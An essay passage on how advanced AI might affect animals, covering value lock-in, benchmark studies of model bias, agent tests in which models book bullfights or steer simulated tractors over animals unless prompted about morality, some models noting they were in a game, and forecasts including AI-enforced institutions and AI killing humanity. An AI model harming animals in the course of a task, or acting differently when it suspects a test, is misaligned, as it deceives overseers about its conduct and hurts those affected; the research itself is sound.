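Opinion that changes quickly can also change back. The share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable reached 71 percent in 2022 but had fallen to 62 percent by May 2026. Cohort replacement, in which younger generations take the place of older ones, changes opinion much more slowly, but the change is harder to undo because the people who held the old view have died.

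Changes in behavior may last longer than changes in opinion. Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in churchgoing and party membership were more likely to last than changes in private attitudes, probably because friends and institutions help sustain them. If good meat substitutes changed how people cook and eat, those new habits might do more than an argument could to make a new opinion of pigs last.

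### AI that argues and AI that reflects

AI could speed up persuasion. In a 2024 experiment by the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, talking with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the AI was correcting factual errors, whereas many people who eat pork already know that pigs suffer. Meat companies could also use AI to persuade people. And even if AI doubled the pace at which attitudes toward same-sex marriage changed, opinion would move by only about 7 points in two years.

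A deeper change would come from AI that was better than people at working out what is right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI progress has been weaker here. Models did worse than humans when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by checking its answers automatically, but they have no such check for how much a hen's pain matters. AI could therefore transform farming well before it can reliably advise people on whether to farm animals.

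Better moral reasoning also has to reach people, and those who never ask an AI for moral arguments would have to hear them from someone else.

### Longer lives

If AI also produced medicine that greatly extended life, cohort replacement would slow. In a stable population, the share of adults replaced each year is one divided by the length of adult life in years, so 2 percent corresponds to 50 years. If adult life lasted 150 years, the rate would fall to about 0.67 percent, and a 15-point gap between new adults and those they replace would move opinion by 0.1 points a year. A 30-point shift in opinion would then take 300 years. People who grew up eating ordinary meat would keep voting and shopping for much longer, and they would probably own most of the wealth.

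This would hardly matter in the next few years, because replacement can contribute less than a point in that time. Later, it would remove a way for societies to outgrow their mistakes even when few people admit to them. The loss might be smaller than it seems, because new generations don't reliably have better values. Children who grow up with obedient robots, for instance, might care less than their parents about whether a machine can suffer.

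Longer lives could also give people more chances to change their views. Kiley and Vaisey found that on some questions, including general political outlook, only adults aged 30 or younger showed lasting change. If people become less open to new ideas because their brains age, medicine that keeps brains young might keep them open. If the cause is that people settle into a job, a marriage and a circle of friends, such medicine won't help, but a person who lives for 150 years may have to start over several times.

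## How AI could fix present practices in place

Even people who lived for 150 years could not make their rules permanent, because opinions, companies and governments would keep changing around them. Advanced AI might make it possible. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the best-known account of how this could work. It is about institutions in general, but an institution that ignored animals could last as long as any other.

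### How a goal could outlast the people who set it

Institutions usually drift from their founders' purposes because the founders die, their successors want something else, and nobody can ask the founders what they meant. A bishop provided for ten chaplains at New College, but later generations kept only one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove each of these causes.

The first step is to preserve the goal. Computers can copy information exactly and repair damaged copies. Suppose there are three copies, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damage between checks, and any copy that differs from the other two is corrected to match them. The repair would fail only if two were damaged between the same checks, which has a chance of about three in a million. More copies reduce the risk further. The founders could also store an AI that had learned their views.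 A written rule against cruelty leaves open whether it covers shrimp, but the AI could answer as the founders would have.

The institution also has to keep pursuing the goal. AI officials would not age or retire. If their decisions began to differ from those of the stored original, the institution could replace them with fresh copies.

Enforcement is the last step. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, clerks and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI could do these jobs and watch for plots, and the institution could keep copies of the AI in many places in case of disaster. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, and their conclusion depends on someone learning how to make AI reliably pursue the goals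 its makers intend.

Error correction would preserve the founders' mistakes as faithfully as their wisdom. Even founders who had nothing against hens could write excellent protections for people, forget to include hens, and leave behind an institution that permanently excluded hens from protection.

Even a much weaker kind of lock-in, in which a rule or habit lasted a few extra decades, would affect trillions of animals, because people now slaughter nearly 900 billion land animals every ten years. This could happen without anyone planning it, through what AI models learn from us, what companies train them to say, who controls them, or what governments and farmers build in the meantime.

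### What models say about animals

Language models learn from text that people have written, so they could pick up today's attitudes to animals and pass them on. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 first-person remarks that treat animals as things to use, such as a boast about durable boots made of buffalo hide. On average, the models labeled 86 percent of the remarks speciesist but only 34 percent morally wrong.

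In line with Western custom, the models condemned 49 percent of the remarks about fur, 38 percent of those about hunting and 28 percent of those about meat. Newer models were not reliably stricter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet condemned 30 percent of the remarks, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, condemned 21 percent. But the test is harsh, because someone can oppose factory farming without thinking it wrong to praise a pair of boots.

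The same study found models less speciesist than the public on questionnaires written for people. Seven models averaged between 1.8 and 3.3 on the Speciesism Scale, compared with about 3.6 for Americans. When asked whether a human or a chimpanzee of equal mental ability should get medicine that only one could have, all seven models were indifferent. Five preferred the chimpanzee when the human had less mental ability. Yet the models nearly always chose to save one person from a sinking boat rather than 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than adults show. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give more weight to mental ability than to species. They also assume that these questionnaires were in the models' training data, so the models may have learned which answers sound ethical.

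In the last test, four models continued sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, the models objected 95 percent of the time. When it was a pig, cow or chicken, they went along with the sentence 59 percent of the time. Mental ability can't explain the difference. Pigs are not obviously less intelligent than dogs, but Western people eat them. The models resemble a person who gives generous answers to general questions about animals but still eats meat.

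Those models are now old, and later tests put more weight on reasoning. Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* describes the first AnimalHarmBench, which combined 50 kinds of animal with 50 question templates and used three AI models as judges. Those judges may share the biases they were testing for. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* replaced the first version with a test of moral reasoning, now called ANIMA. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) explains that ANIMA's 26 questions range from farming to city planning and fictional species, and that models score poorly if they refuse to discuss animals.

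The major models in the first round of results all scored between 0.65 and 0.70 out of 1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 0.56 to 0.72, above all the major models, after training on about 3,000 artificial texts about compassion. The designers chose questions about situations that the training texts didn't cover, but they developed the test alongside their training experiments, so it may give higher scores to the kind of answer that such training teaches. The result suggests that what models say about animals is easy to change, in either direction.

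### What models do when nobody mentions animals

An AI agent that books trips or runs a farm affects animals through its actions, and recent tests suggest that these differ from what it says. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that were given a travel agent's tools. A customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville without mentioning animals. The model could book a bullfight, a flamenco show or one of several other outings, and the bullfight matched the request best. Choosing at random would have avoided the harmful options 65 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7 percent of the time, and each of the other nine models did so less than half the time.

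Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* that a model may choose the harmful option only because it fits the user's request. They had no figures for human travel agents, who might well make the same choice.

The models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1 percent of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2 percent. They tended to avoid an activity more often when more of the public discussion about it concerned its effect on animals (rank correlation 0.58), though thirteen scenarios are too few to establish the link firmly. We would expect this pattern if the models had learned which practices people already criticize, rather than a principle they could apply to other practices. If so, they would be least protective of animals whose treatment nobody has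 complained about yet.

When the models' standing instructions described their employer as an ethical travel company that favors trips good for "the people, animals, and places", the share of bookings that avoided harm rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, and Opus 4.8 reached 94 percent. The models could recognize the problem, but most acted on it only when their employer seemed to care.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect when sparing animals used extra fuel. Nine models steered tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, usually for 2 units of fuel. The tractors carried enough fuel to spare every animal. The models avoided almost every rock, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the choice.

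In one version, the instructions told the models that their score depended on crops, teamwork and morality, without defining morality. The other version left morality out. The table gives the share of encounters in which each model drove over the animal, for the eight models with usable results in both versions.

| Model | Morality in the instructions | Morality left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
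| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The first six models reason before they answer, and the last two can't. When the researchers switched off Haiku's reasoning, it ran over 94 percent of the animals even though its instructions mentioned morality. So to spare the animals, a model needed both a prompt to consider morality and the ability to reason before answering.

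It also took little to make the models less merciful. Four lines about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of driving over animals from about 3 to 18 percent and Gemini's from about 4 to 39 percent. Sonnet 5 also drove over more animals when going around them used more fuel, from 17 percent at 1 unit to 39 percent at 8, though Terra still spared about 95 percent at the highest fuel use. Economic convenience affects how people treat animals in the same way.

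In the tractor test, all nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and over boars more often than pigs. In the earlier sentence test, models defended dolphins but went along with eating pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models in the tractor test were partly protecting the farmer's property, which would mean that pigs were safer than boars partly because they were worth money.

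The rates of nearly 100 percent probably exaggerate what the models would do with a real tractor. Their instructions said to act as though the consequences were real, but some of the models' responses mentioned that they were in a game, and people who would brake for a real pig might drive over one in a video game. The contrast between the two sets of instructions is more informative. Together with the travel test, it suggests that current models have no firm view of animals and mostly adopt the priorities of whoever writes their instructions, which in a meat company would be to produce cheap meat.

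### What developers write down

Developers can try to give a model values that stay the same no matter who uses it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company treats it as the final authority on the subject. It includes the welfare of animals and other sentient beings in an unordered list of more than a dozen values that Claude should weigh against each other. Anthropic explains that Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible answers, and that this material can train later versions of Claude. A value expressed in a single line can therefore pass from one generation of models to the next, much as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine, though people at Anthropic can still rewrite that line.

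Other companies have been less specific. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec set a goal of preventing serious harm to "users or others", which leaves open whether "others" includes animals. Google's AI Principles, as revised in February 2025, refer to people, society and human rights but not to animals. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risks to non-human welfare, as Brazilek and colleagues point out in the travel study, but these risks are not among the four that every company signing the code must assess, and the code doesn't require any particular test.

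It is hard to tell whether the line about animals in Anthropic's constitution has made a difference. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first among models for concern for animals on Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, although its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had ranked last. Faunalytics credits the constitution. One animal advocate gave the same explanation but later withdrew it, and now thinks Claude does well because Anthropic trains its models to have values, while most competitors train theirs to be obedient tools. That could explain why Claude does better than other companies' models, but not why one Claude model came last and the next came first. Anthropic changed many things between the two models, so the ranking doesn't show the effect of one line. If the scores were as close as they were on AnimalHarmBench 2.0, a small improvement would have been enough to move a model from last place to first.

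Whatever the cause, the improvement didn't carry over to behavior. In an early version of the travel test, Opus 4.6 avoided the harmful options only about a third of the time. CaML, the research group behind the test, called this an alignment failure because Claude's guidelines tell it to consider animals.

How a model is trained affects how widely it applies a value. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on examples that closely resembled a test of misconduct. The models did better on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misconduct on the test to about zero, and training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped. The experiments did not test how models treat animals. If the same pattern holds there, a model that has learned why suffering matters should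 spare more animals in unfamiliar situations than one that has learned a list of approved answers about hens.

### Training concern for animals out

A company could also remove concern for animals deliberately. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* predicts that users will complain if AI models lecture them about meat, and that companies will respond by training models to say that eating it is fine. Companies can train a model to stay neutral on religion and party politics because everyone knows that people disagree about them. But most people eat meat, and many of them don't consider it controversial, so they want just a recipe when they ask how to cook veal.

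The essay warns that this training could affect more than a model's views on food. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 90 statements about a person's life, including that he moved to Munich at 24 and had a German shepherd. The statements fit Hitler, and the model began to act like him, though none of them expressed his views. In the same way, a model trained to dismiss animals might learn that its role is to hold the opinions of an average American in 2026. It would then resist moral progress on every subject, and later models trained on its answers might too.

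This is a prediction. The essay doesn't report that any company has done it, and it describes today's models as remarkably favorable to animals. The comparison with Hitler is also weaker than it looks, because those 90 facts pointed to one man, while billions of people with very different values think eating meat is fine. It is much less clear what else a model would infer from that opinion. The commercial pressure is more plausible, because a company loses customers if its model annoys them, but animal suffering doesn't hurt its business.

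### Power, laws and barns

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a different danger, an unlikely but severe outcome in which AI as capable as humans concentrates the world's economy in a few hands and breaks democratic institutions. Ordinary voters passed the cage bans in Massachusetts and California. If voters lost their power, animals would depend on what the economy's few owners happened to care about. That might go well, since anyone so rich could easily afford to protect animals, but nobody could force an indifferent owner to do it.

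Automation could also hide farms from the public. *What could AI mean for animals?* reports the pessimists' fear that AI will remove the last few constraints on how badly farmers can treat animals. One of these constraints is that farms need workers. Much of the footage campaigners show comes from people who took farm jobs to film with hidden cameras, and a farm run by robots would have no such jobs.

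Laws can preserve a practice after the reasons for it have gone. *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Lizka and Ben West, 2025) gives the example of the US Department of Agriculture buying surplus farm products. Lizka and West worry that rules like this, perhaps with AI to enforce them, could keep animal farms in business even if nobody wanted the meat. They compare the purchases to contracts that keep paying American dockworkers after machines have taken over their work. The department buys only a small fraction of the country's meat, so its present purchases couldn't support the industry alone, but farm lobbies could ask for much more if demand fell.

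Italy banned cultivated meat in 2023, and Florida and Alabama banned its sale in 2024. Voters gave up almost nothing, because there was hardly any cultivated meat to buy. Shoppers will have a reason to want the bans repealed only if cultivated meat becomes cheap and good. A legislature could then repeal an ordinary law, but a ban written into an international treaty or built into widely used AI systems would be harder to undo.

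New rules may leave animals out because nobody thinks to include them. Singleton (2025), in *Preventing Animal Suffering Lock-in*, argues that people rebuild institutions during economic upheavals and that the new institutions' starting assumptions are then hard to change. Singleton found that writing on degrowth, a movement that wants economies to stop pursuing growth, rarely treats animals as having interests of their own. Such a movement could promote local food from intensive chicken farms, and a biotechnology boom could bring insect farms with trillions of animals. Upheaval also creates openings to help animals, because declining industries lose political influence. If AI made farming less important to the economy, farm lobbies might lose the power to block reform.

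Investment can delay change even without a law. Suppose pork costs a farm $3 a kilogram to produce, including $1 to repay the loan for its building. If a substitute brought the price down to $2.50, no one would build another farm like it, because the price would no longer cover the full cost. But the existing farm would keep running, since the owner owes the loan either way and still earns 50 cents a kilogram toward it. Closing would make sense only if the price fell below $2. Farms built during an AI boom could therefore keep running for decades after it stopped being profitable to build them, though their buildings would eventually wear out, unlike a stored goal.

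Competition could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Lizka and Ben West point out that cruelty-free farms struggle today because they cost more to run, however kind the farmer is. If AI managers compete too, those that spend more on hens' welfare may lose business to those that don't. The values a developer gives one model would then matter less than whether laws make every competitor pay the same welfare costs.

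### Instilling values or leaving them open

Anyone who wants to prevent a bad lock-in has to decide whether to train concern for animals into AI now. The case for doing so is that models can already take animal welfare into account but mostly don't while they work. In the tractor game, two Claude models' kill rates fell below 1 percent when they were told that their treatment of animals would count toward the score. Training could make models respond this way without depending on an employer's instructions.

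Some people in AI safety object that training AI models to side with animals would invite every interest group to demand the same for its own values. So far, developers have mostly avoided training models to take sides on contested questions. If animal advocates changed that, meat companies, churches, political parties and governments could follow, and most of them have more money and power than the advocates. Animals would probably lose that contest. But advocates can't prevent it just by staying out, because meat companies can see for themselves that AI models influence what people eat.

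Lizka and Ben West have other doubts. Developers may train future models by entirely different methods, so values instilled today might not last. Values that did last could do harm if they were too specific. For example, the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which activists adopted in Bolivia in 2010, gives every being a right not to have its genetic structure disrupted in ways that threaten its health. An AI that enforced this right strictly might forbid breeders to create farm animals that feel less pain. An AI with the goal of improving the lives of farm animals might even keep farms open so that it could continue to pursue that goal. Lizka and West are more positive about general values than about specific rules, such as limits on what farmers may do to hens.

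The alternative is to keep AI correctable, so that people can change its values when they find mistakes. Anthropic's constitution favors this approach. It gives priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, even over the model's own ethical judgment, because current models may have flawed values that they do not detect. This guards against an AI acting on a confident but mistaken view of what is good for animals.

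However, correctability alone can't protect animals. People who can correct a model's mistakes can also remove the weight it gives to pigs' welfare, and if they care mainly about cheap pork, a correctable AI will help them get it. Developers also can't leave the question of how to treat animals entirely open, because models will have to accept or refuse requests such as booking a bullfight while people are still deciding. A model with no position on the question will do whatever is convenient for whoever deploys it.

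The two approaches are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. A developer could train a model to take any being's suffering seriously, to point out when a task would cause a lot of suffering, and to accept correction from people who disagree. This would require much less agreement than a detailed code of animal rights. It also fits what Kutasov and colleagues found about training models on reasons. It could still fail commercially if customers found the model tiresome.

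Lock-in could also preserve gains. A permanent rule would have stopped Massachusetts from relaxing its egg law in 2021. Lewis Bollard, replying to Lizka and Ben West, suggested that even after radical change, McDonald's might survive and have no reason to drop its promise to use only cage-free eggs. West answered that companies already use a 40 percent rise in egg prices as an excuse to break such promises, and that a complete upheaval of the economy would give them a much stronger excuse. If he is right, today's voluntary promises are too weak to lock in gains.

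Stronger guarantees also carry a risk, because reformers don't know which of their victories they will later find inadequate. Campaigners had good reason to welcome the European Union's ban on barren battery cages, though it left larger cages legal. If those terms had been permanent, no government could have agreed to end cages altogether, as people later signed an initiative to demand.

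## What informed forecasters expect for animals after advanced AI

Anyone deciding today which protections for animals to make permanent has to guess what people will want, what farms will cost and who will hold power decades from now. Some people have put numbers on these guesses. They draw on the same history, surveys and tests as everyone else, so their estimates add judgment about how to weigh that evidence.

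### The debate of March 2026

Many of the estimates come from the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. From March 23 to 29, 2026, its users debated a statement whose final wording was "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" (EA Forum, 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly every mental task.

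The wording of the debate statement took several attempts. An early draft, in *Help me refine the Forum's choice debate topic*, began "By default" and covered all sentient beings. *Announcing*, the organizer Toby Tremlett's post introducing the debate, used a version in which AGI would "probably" go well for animals, and defined "probably" as 70 percent. A commenter objected that a threshold doesn't suit a vote on a sliding scale from full disagreement to full agreement, because someone who put the chance at 60 percent should simply vote no and someone who put it at 80 percent should vote yes. Tremlett dropped "probably", but at least one prominent participant kept using the 70 percent threshold.

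Any logged-in user could vote, and Tremlett (2026) let voters decide what "AGI" and "goes well" meant in *AGI & Animals*. Steven Rouk said the final chart leaned slightly toward disagreement, with clusters at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree" and a large gap at "mostly agree".

People used the same position to express different beliefs, so the chart doesn't show an average probability. Jim Buhler explained that his vote of 0 percent, despite looking like extreme pessimism, meant he was confident only that nobody has good reason to believe the statement or its opposite.

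### The main estimates

In a post he spent only a few days on, Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the research group Wild Animal Initiative, estimated a roughly 30 percent chance that animals do well if humans do. He thinks AGI is most likely to go well for humans if developers give it roughly the values of an average person today, and those values permit factory farming. An AI that disregarded animals would then be working as intended. If AGI arrives within about five years, people will also have little time to improve their values before something locks them in. He thinks animals could still do well if people stay free to change their values, or by accident, for instance because cultivated meat becomes cheaper.

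Dickens once trusted that extrapolated human values would include all sentient beings, but he put the odds near even on the debate question. An AI-written summary that Tremlett posted during the debate attributes this to the way developers now train AI, which is unlike coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In the main thread, however, Dickens recalled that he had put the chance at about 70 percent in another post, and he wondered whether he should vote in the exact middle of the scale. The gap between the two figures suggests that neither is precise.

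Aidan Kankyoku, an animal advocate, also said 70 percent. He considers AI the first real reason to hope that factory farming will end within our lifetimes, since he expects the number of farmed animals to keep rising without it. But he doesn't find 70 percent reassuring, because he says many people who work on AI safety also see only about a 70 percent chance that a fast transition to AGI goes well for humans. Multiplying the two gives 49 percent, slightly less than an even chance of a good outcome for animals. Kankyoku concludes that developers should train AI to care about animals specifically, and he would say the same if the risk to animals were only 10 percent.

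Multiplying the two 70 percent estimates works only if the second is the chance that animals do well in futures where humans do well, which was the question debated. Even then, the resulting 49 percent is the chance that both do well. The total chance that animals do well also includes futures in which AI goes badly for humans but well for animals. For example, farming would end if AI killed everyone. If half of the futures that are bad for humans were good for animals, the total would be 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64.

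Buhler argues that ending animal farming can't be counted as a benefit of AI safety, because an AI that killed or disempowered humans would probably end it too, and keeping humans in charge preserves the species that runs the farms. He thinks strong considerations point both ways, that every forecaster has probably missed some, and that judgments about how to weigh them would be no more accurate than chance. His argument is a good reason not to act on the difference between 45 and 55 percent. It is less convincing for narrower questions, such as whether most meat will still come from animals, because evidence about prices and tastes is directly relevant to them.

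### What counts as going well

Eckerström Liedholm applied a stricter standard to animals than to humans. He would say AGI had gone well for humans if they were at least as well off as they are now, but well for animals only if their good experiences outweighed their bad ones and the ratio was clearly better than today's. Lee Wall, who took part in Tremlett's live discussion, set a much higher standard for humans and would not call a future good for them if it locked in current values or left power in a few hands.

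These definitions can put two people on opposite sides of the vote even if they agree about every possible future. Imagine 100 possible futures in which humans are at least as well off as now. In 60 of them, today's values are locked in, and animals do well in 6 of the 60. In the other 40, people can still change their values, and animals do well in 24. Eckerström Liedholm's definition counts all 100 futures, so the chance that animals do well is 30 percent. Wall's excludes the 60 locked-in futures, so the chance is 24 in 40, or 60 percent.

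Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who co-founded Rethink Priorities, pointed out another ambiguity. The statement could mean that whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals. Wildeford doubts this, because developers may train AI to imitate the human values of the 2020s, and what happens to animals would then depend on how those values change. The statement could also be a guess about what the world would be like if things had gone well for humans, for whatever reason. Such a world would probably be very rich and technologically advanced, and perhaps mostly digital or spread across space, so factory farms might no longer make economic sense. Wildeford voted near the middle as a compromise between the two readings.

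If engineers learn to make AI obey people reliably, their method might itself do nothing for hens. A world where it succeeded might still have few caged hens, because people there had found something they would rather eat. Judging whether ordinary AI safety work is enough to protect animals therefore requires an answer to Wildeford's first question, while estimating how many hens will live in cages in 2080 requires an answer to the second.

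### Who was forecasting

The voters chose to take part, and Forum users care about animals more than most people do. In October 2024, 564 of them voted on whether an extra $100 million would do more good for animals than for global health. The average vote was 0.70, where 1 meant full agreement. Caring about animals could bias their forecasts in either direction. They may expect others to come to share their view, or they may be pessimistic after years of watching others ignore it.

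The estimates also aren't independent, because participants read and answered one another. *Best of*, the organizer's selection of highlights, counts 18 posts written for the debate and notes that Dickens wrote one for every day of the week. One voter gave little reasoning, explaining a vote with the word "vibes".

Forecasters usually earn trust by making many predictions that others can check. Nobody has such a record for how societies treat animals after AGI. The closest comparison is a century of forecasts about the end of meat, most of which were wrong. These numbers are therefore best read as summaries of arguments, which differ a great deal between farmed and wild animals.

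### Farmed animals

The main reason to expect factory farming to end is that meat can be produced without animals that can suffer. Wall thinks the best possible way to make meat, or something people like more, would avoid such animals, perhaps by using cultivated cells or chickens without brains. Wall gives more than 85 percent odds that factory farms will be gone a century after AGI, but thinks automation could make them worse first.

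Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West warned in their review that farm subsidies could outlast demand for meat. They also expect other technologies to replace farmed animals, as the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons. They expect little about the world to be the same by about 2035, so they advise advocates to give almost no weight to a reform's effects after such a transformation, unless there is a specific reason to expect those effects to last. One evaluation of a Polish animal charity assumed that companies' welfare promises would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West reduced this to nine years after accounting for upheaval caused by AI. They spent about three days on their review and hold its conclusions tentatively.

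*Incumbents Might Be Replaced During AI Takeoff, Including in Animal Agriculture* observes that farming uses less mental labor than most industries, so cheap AI alone may change it little. A boom in robots and factories might follow, and it would be a greater threat to existing farms.

Forecasters disagree mainly about whether cheap alternatives would then replace meat from animals. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave an 80 percent chance that cultivated meat will be developed and a 70 percent chance that it will then displace factory farms, or 56 percent overall. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* accepts the first estimate but lowers the second to 40 percent, or 32 percent overall. It expects preference rather than price to decide the outcome, and only 13 percent of consumers today say they would prefer cultivated meat.

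Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities listed what would have to happen between a scientific breakthrough and the end of animal farming. Companies would have to build many more factories. By one estimate, supplying 0.3 percent of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the bioreactor capacity of the whole pharmaceutical industry. Regulators in many countries would have to approve the products, legislatures would have to repeal their bans, and shoppers would have to trust food that many of them find unnatural. At a conference in 2026, most panelists chose fast regulatory approval over a 100,000-liter bioreactor or a huge cut in the cost of feeding cells.

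To show how such barriers add up, McKay gave illustrative chances of overcoming each one: 95 percent for the science, 85 for manufacturing, 50 for regulators, 40 for politics and 70 for consumers. The chance of overcoming all five is

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.70 ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percent. She stressed that these were examples and not her predictions.

The result depends heavily on treating the barriers as independent, and they probably aren't. A country that saw its neighbors profit from cultivated meat might speed up approval and repeal its ban at the same time. If the barriers were so closely linked that any world that overcame the hardest one also overcame the rest, the chance would be 40 percent, the lowest single probability in the chain. McKay also had in mind AI that performs about as well as human experts, in a world with institutions like today's. Wall doubts that state bans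 on cultivated meat would survive long after AGI.

Some barriers to cultivated meat may fall without AI. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* reports that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority on Islamic law, conditionally approved eating cultivated meat in May 2025. If Muslims did not consider it halal, up to two billion people might refuse it. But *AI and Cultivated Meat*, a longer report from McKay's organization, Rethink Priorities, also predicts that institutions or consumers will become the main obstacle if AI tools work as well as hoped.

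Eckerström Liedholm cites Yip Fai Tse, who argued in 2022 that the expected number of animals farmed in the future might be very large. The expected number is the average over all possible futures, weighted by how likely they are. A small chance of farms on a great many planets can make this average large even if farming probably ends. In the debate, Kankyoku thought people were more likely to take factory farms into space than to take nature there.

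Another participant replied that nobody could run a colony on Mars or a starship while keeping a thousand cows to make cheese. This is convincing for cows, but less so for insects or fish, which need less feed and space. It also doesn't cover animals kept for reasons other than food, such as research. Tse's argument still depends on the small chance not being negligible, and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether it is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

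People who work on AI safety often find such scenarios hard to take seriously. A commenter on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* reports that effective altruists who don't focus on animals tend to be nearly certain that transformative AI will end factory farming, while most who do focus on animals see an unacceptably high risk that it will continue. The commenter suspects that both groups are biased, animal advocates because they want their work to stay important and the others because they may be overconfident about very strange futures. The two groups may also be picturing different futures, since one AI safety researcher in the same discussion expected few biological humans to remain even if all went well.

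### Wild animals

Cheap cultivated meat would not help a wild bird dying of parasites, because the bird's suffering doesn't come from making a product that a substitute could replace. Wealth and technology would help wild animals only if people deliberately used them to reduce suffering in nature, or reduced it by accident while changing nature for other reasons. Tristan Katz, who thought the debate should focus on wild animals because most animals are wild, put the chance of a good outcome at 20 percent.

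Alistair Stewart was more hopeful. He argued that most people feel sad when they see hyenas eat a baby gazelle alive, and that a powerful enough AI could stop this on request while keeping nature beautiful and complex. A participant called Jo replied that the cause seems too obscure for people to change their minds about. Wall worries that people could lock in the belief that nature is good as it is and should be left alone. Hardly anyone today could act on Stewart's idea, so we know very little about what people would choose if they could.

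These forecasters think the greatest danger is that people will spread nature to other planets. Filling a barren world with forests and oceans would also fill it with animals that starve, sicken and eat one another. Jo thinks AGI would improve animals' situation in most futures but still expects it to be bad for them on balance, because the worst futures are so much worse than the best ones are good. Ending all animal suffering on Earth would help far fewer animals than could suffer if people filled an enormous number of planets with life.

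Jo puts the chance that a rogue AI would spread animals to other planets at 0.1 percent or less, and thinks an AI friendly to humans would be at least ten times as likely to do it. Suppose the chances are 0.1 and 1 percent, and that either AI would fill a thousand planets with as many wild animals as Earth has. The rogue AI would then add one Earth's worth of wild animals in expectation, and the friendly one would add ten. If most wild animals have bad lives, a future that is better for people could be much worse for animals. Tremlett objected that only the most capable AI could transform planets, and that such AI may be the hardest to control, so AI might have gone wrong in most scenarios where planets are transformed. Jo found the objection fair but doubted that it would reverse the conclusion.

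All of this assumes that wild animals' lives contain more suffering than enjoyment. If the opposite is true, spreading nature could be one of the best things people ever do, and paving over habitats would be a disaster. Eckerström Liedholm thinks suffering probably outweighs enjoyment but is very unsure. He argues that people this uncertain should put great effort into finding out and avoid committing themselves before they know.
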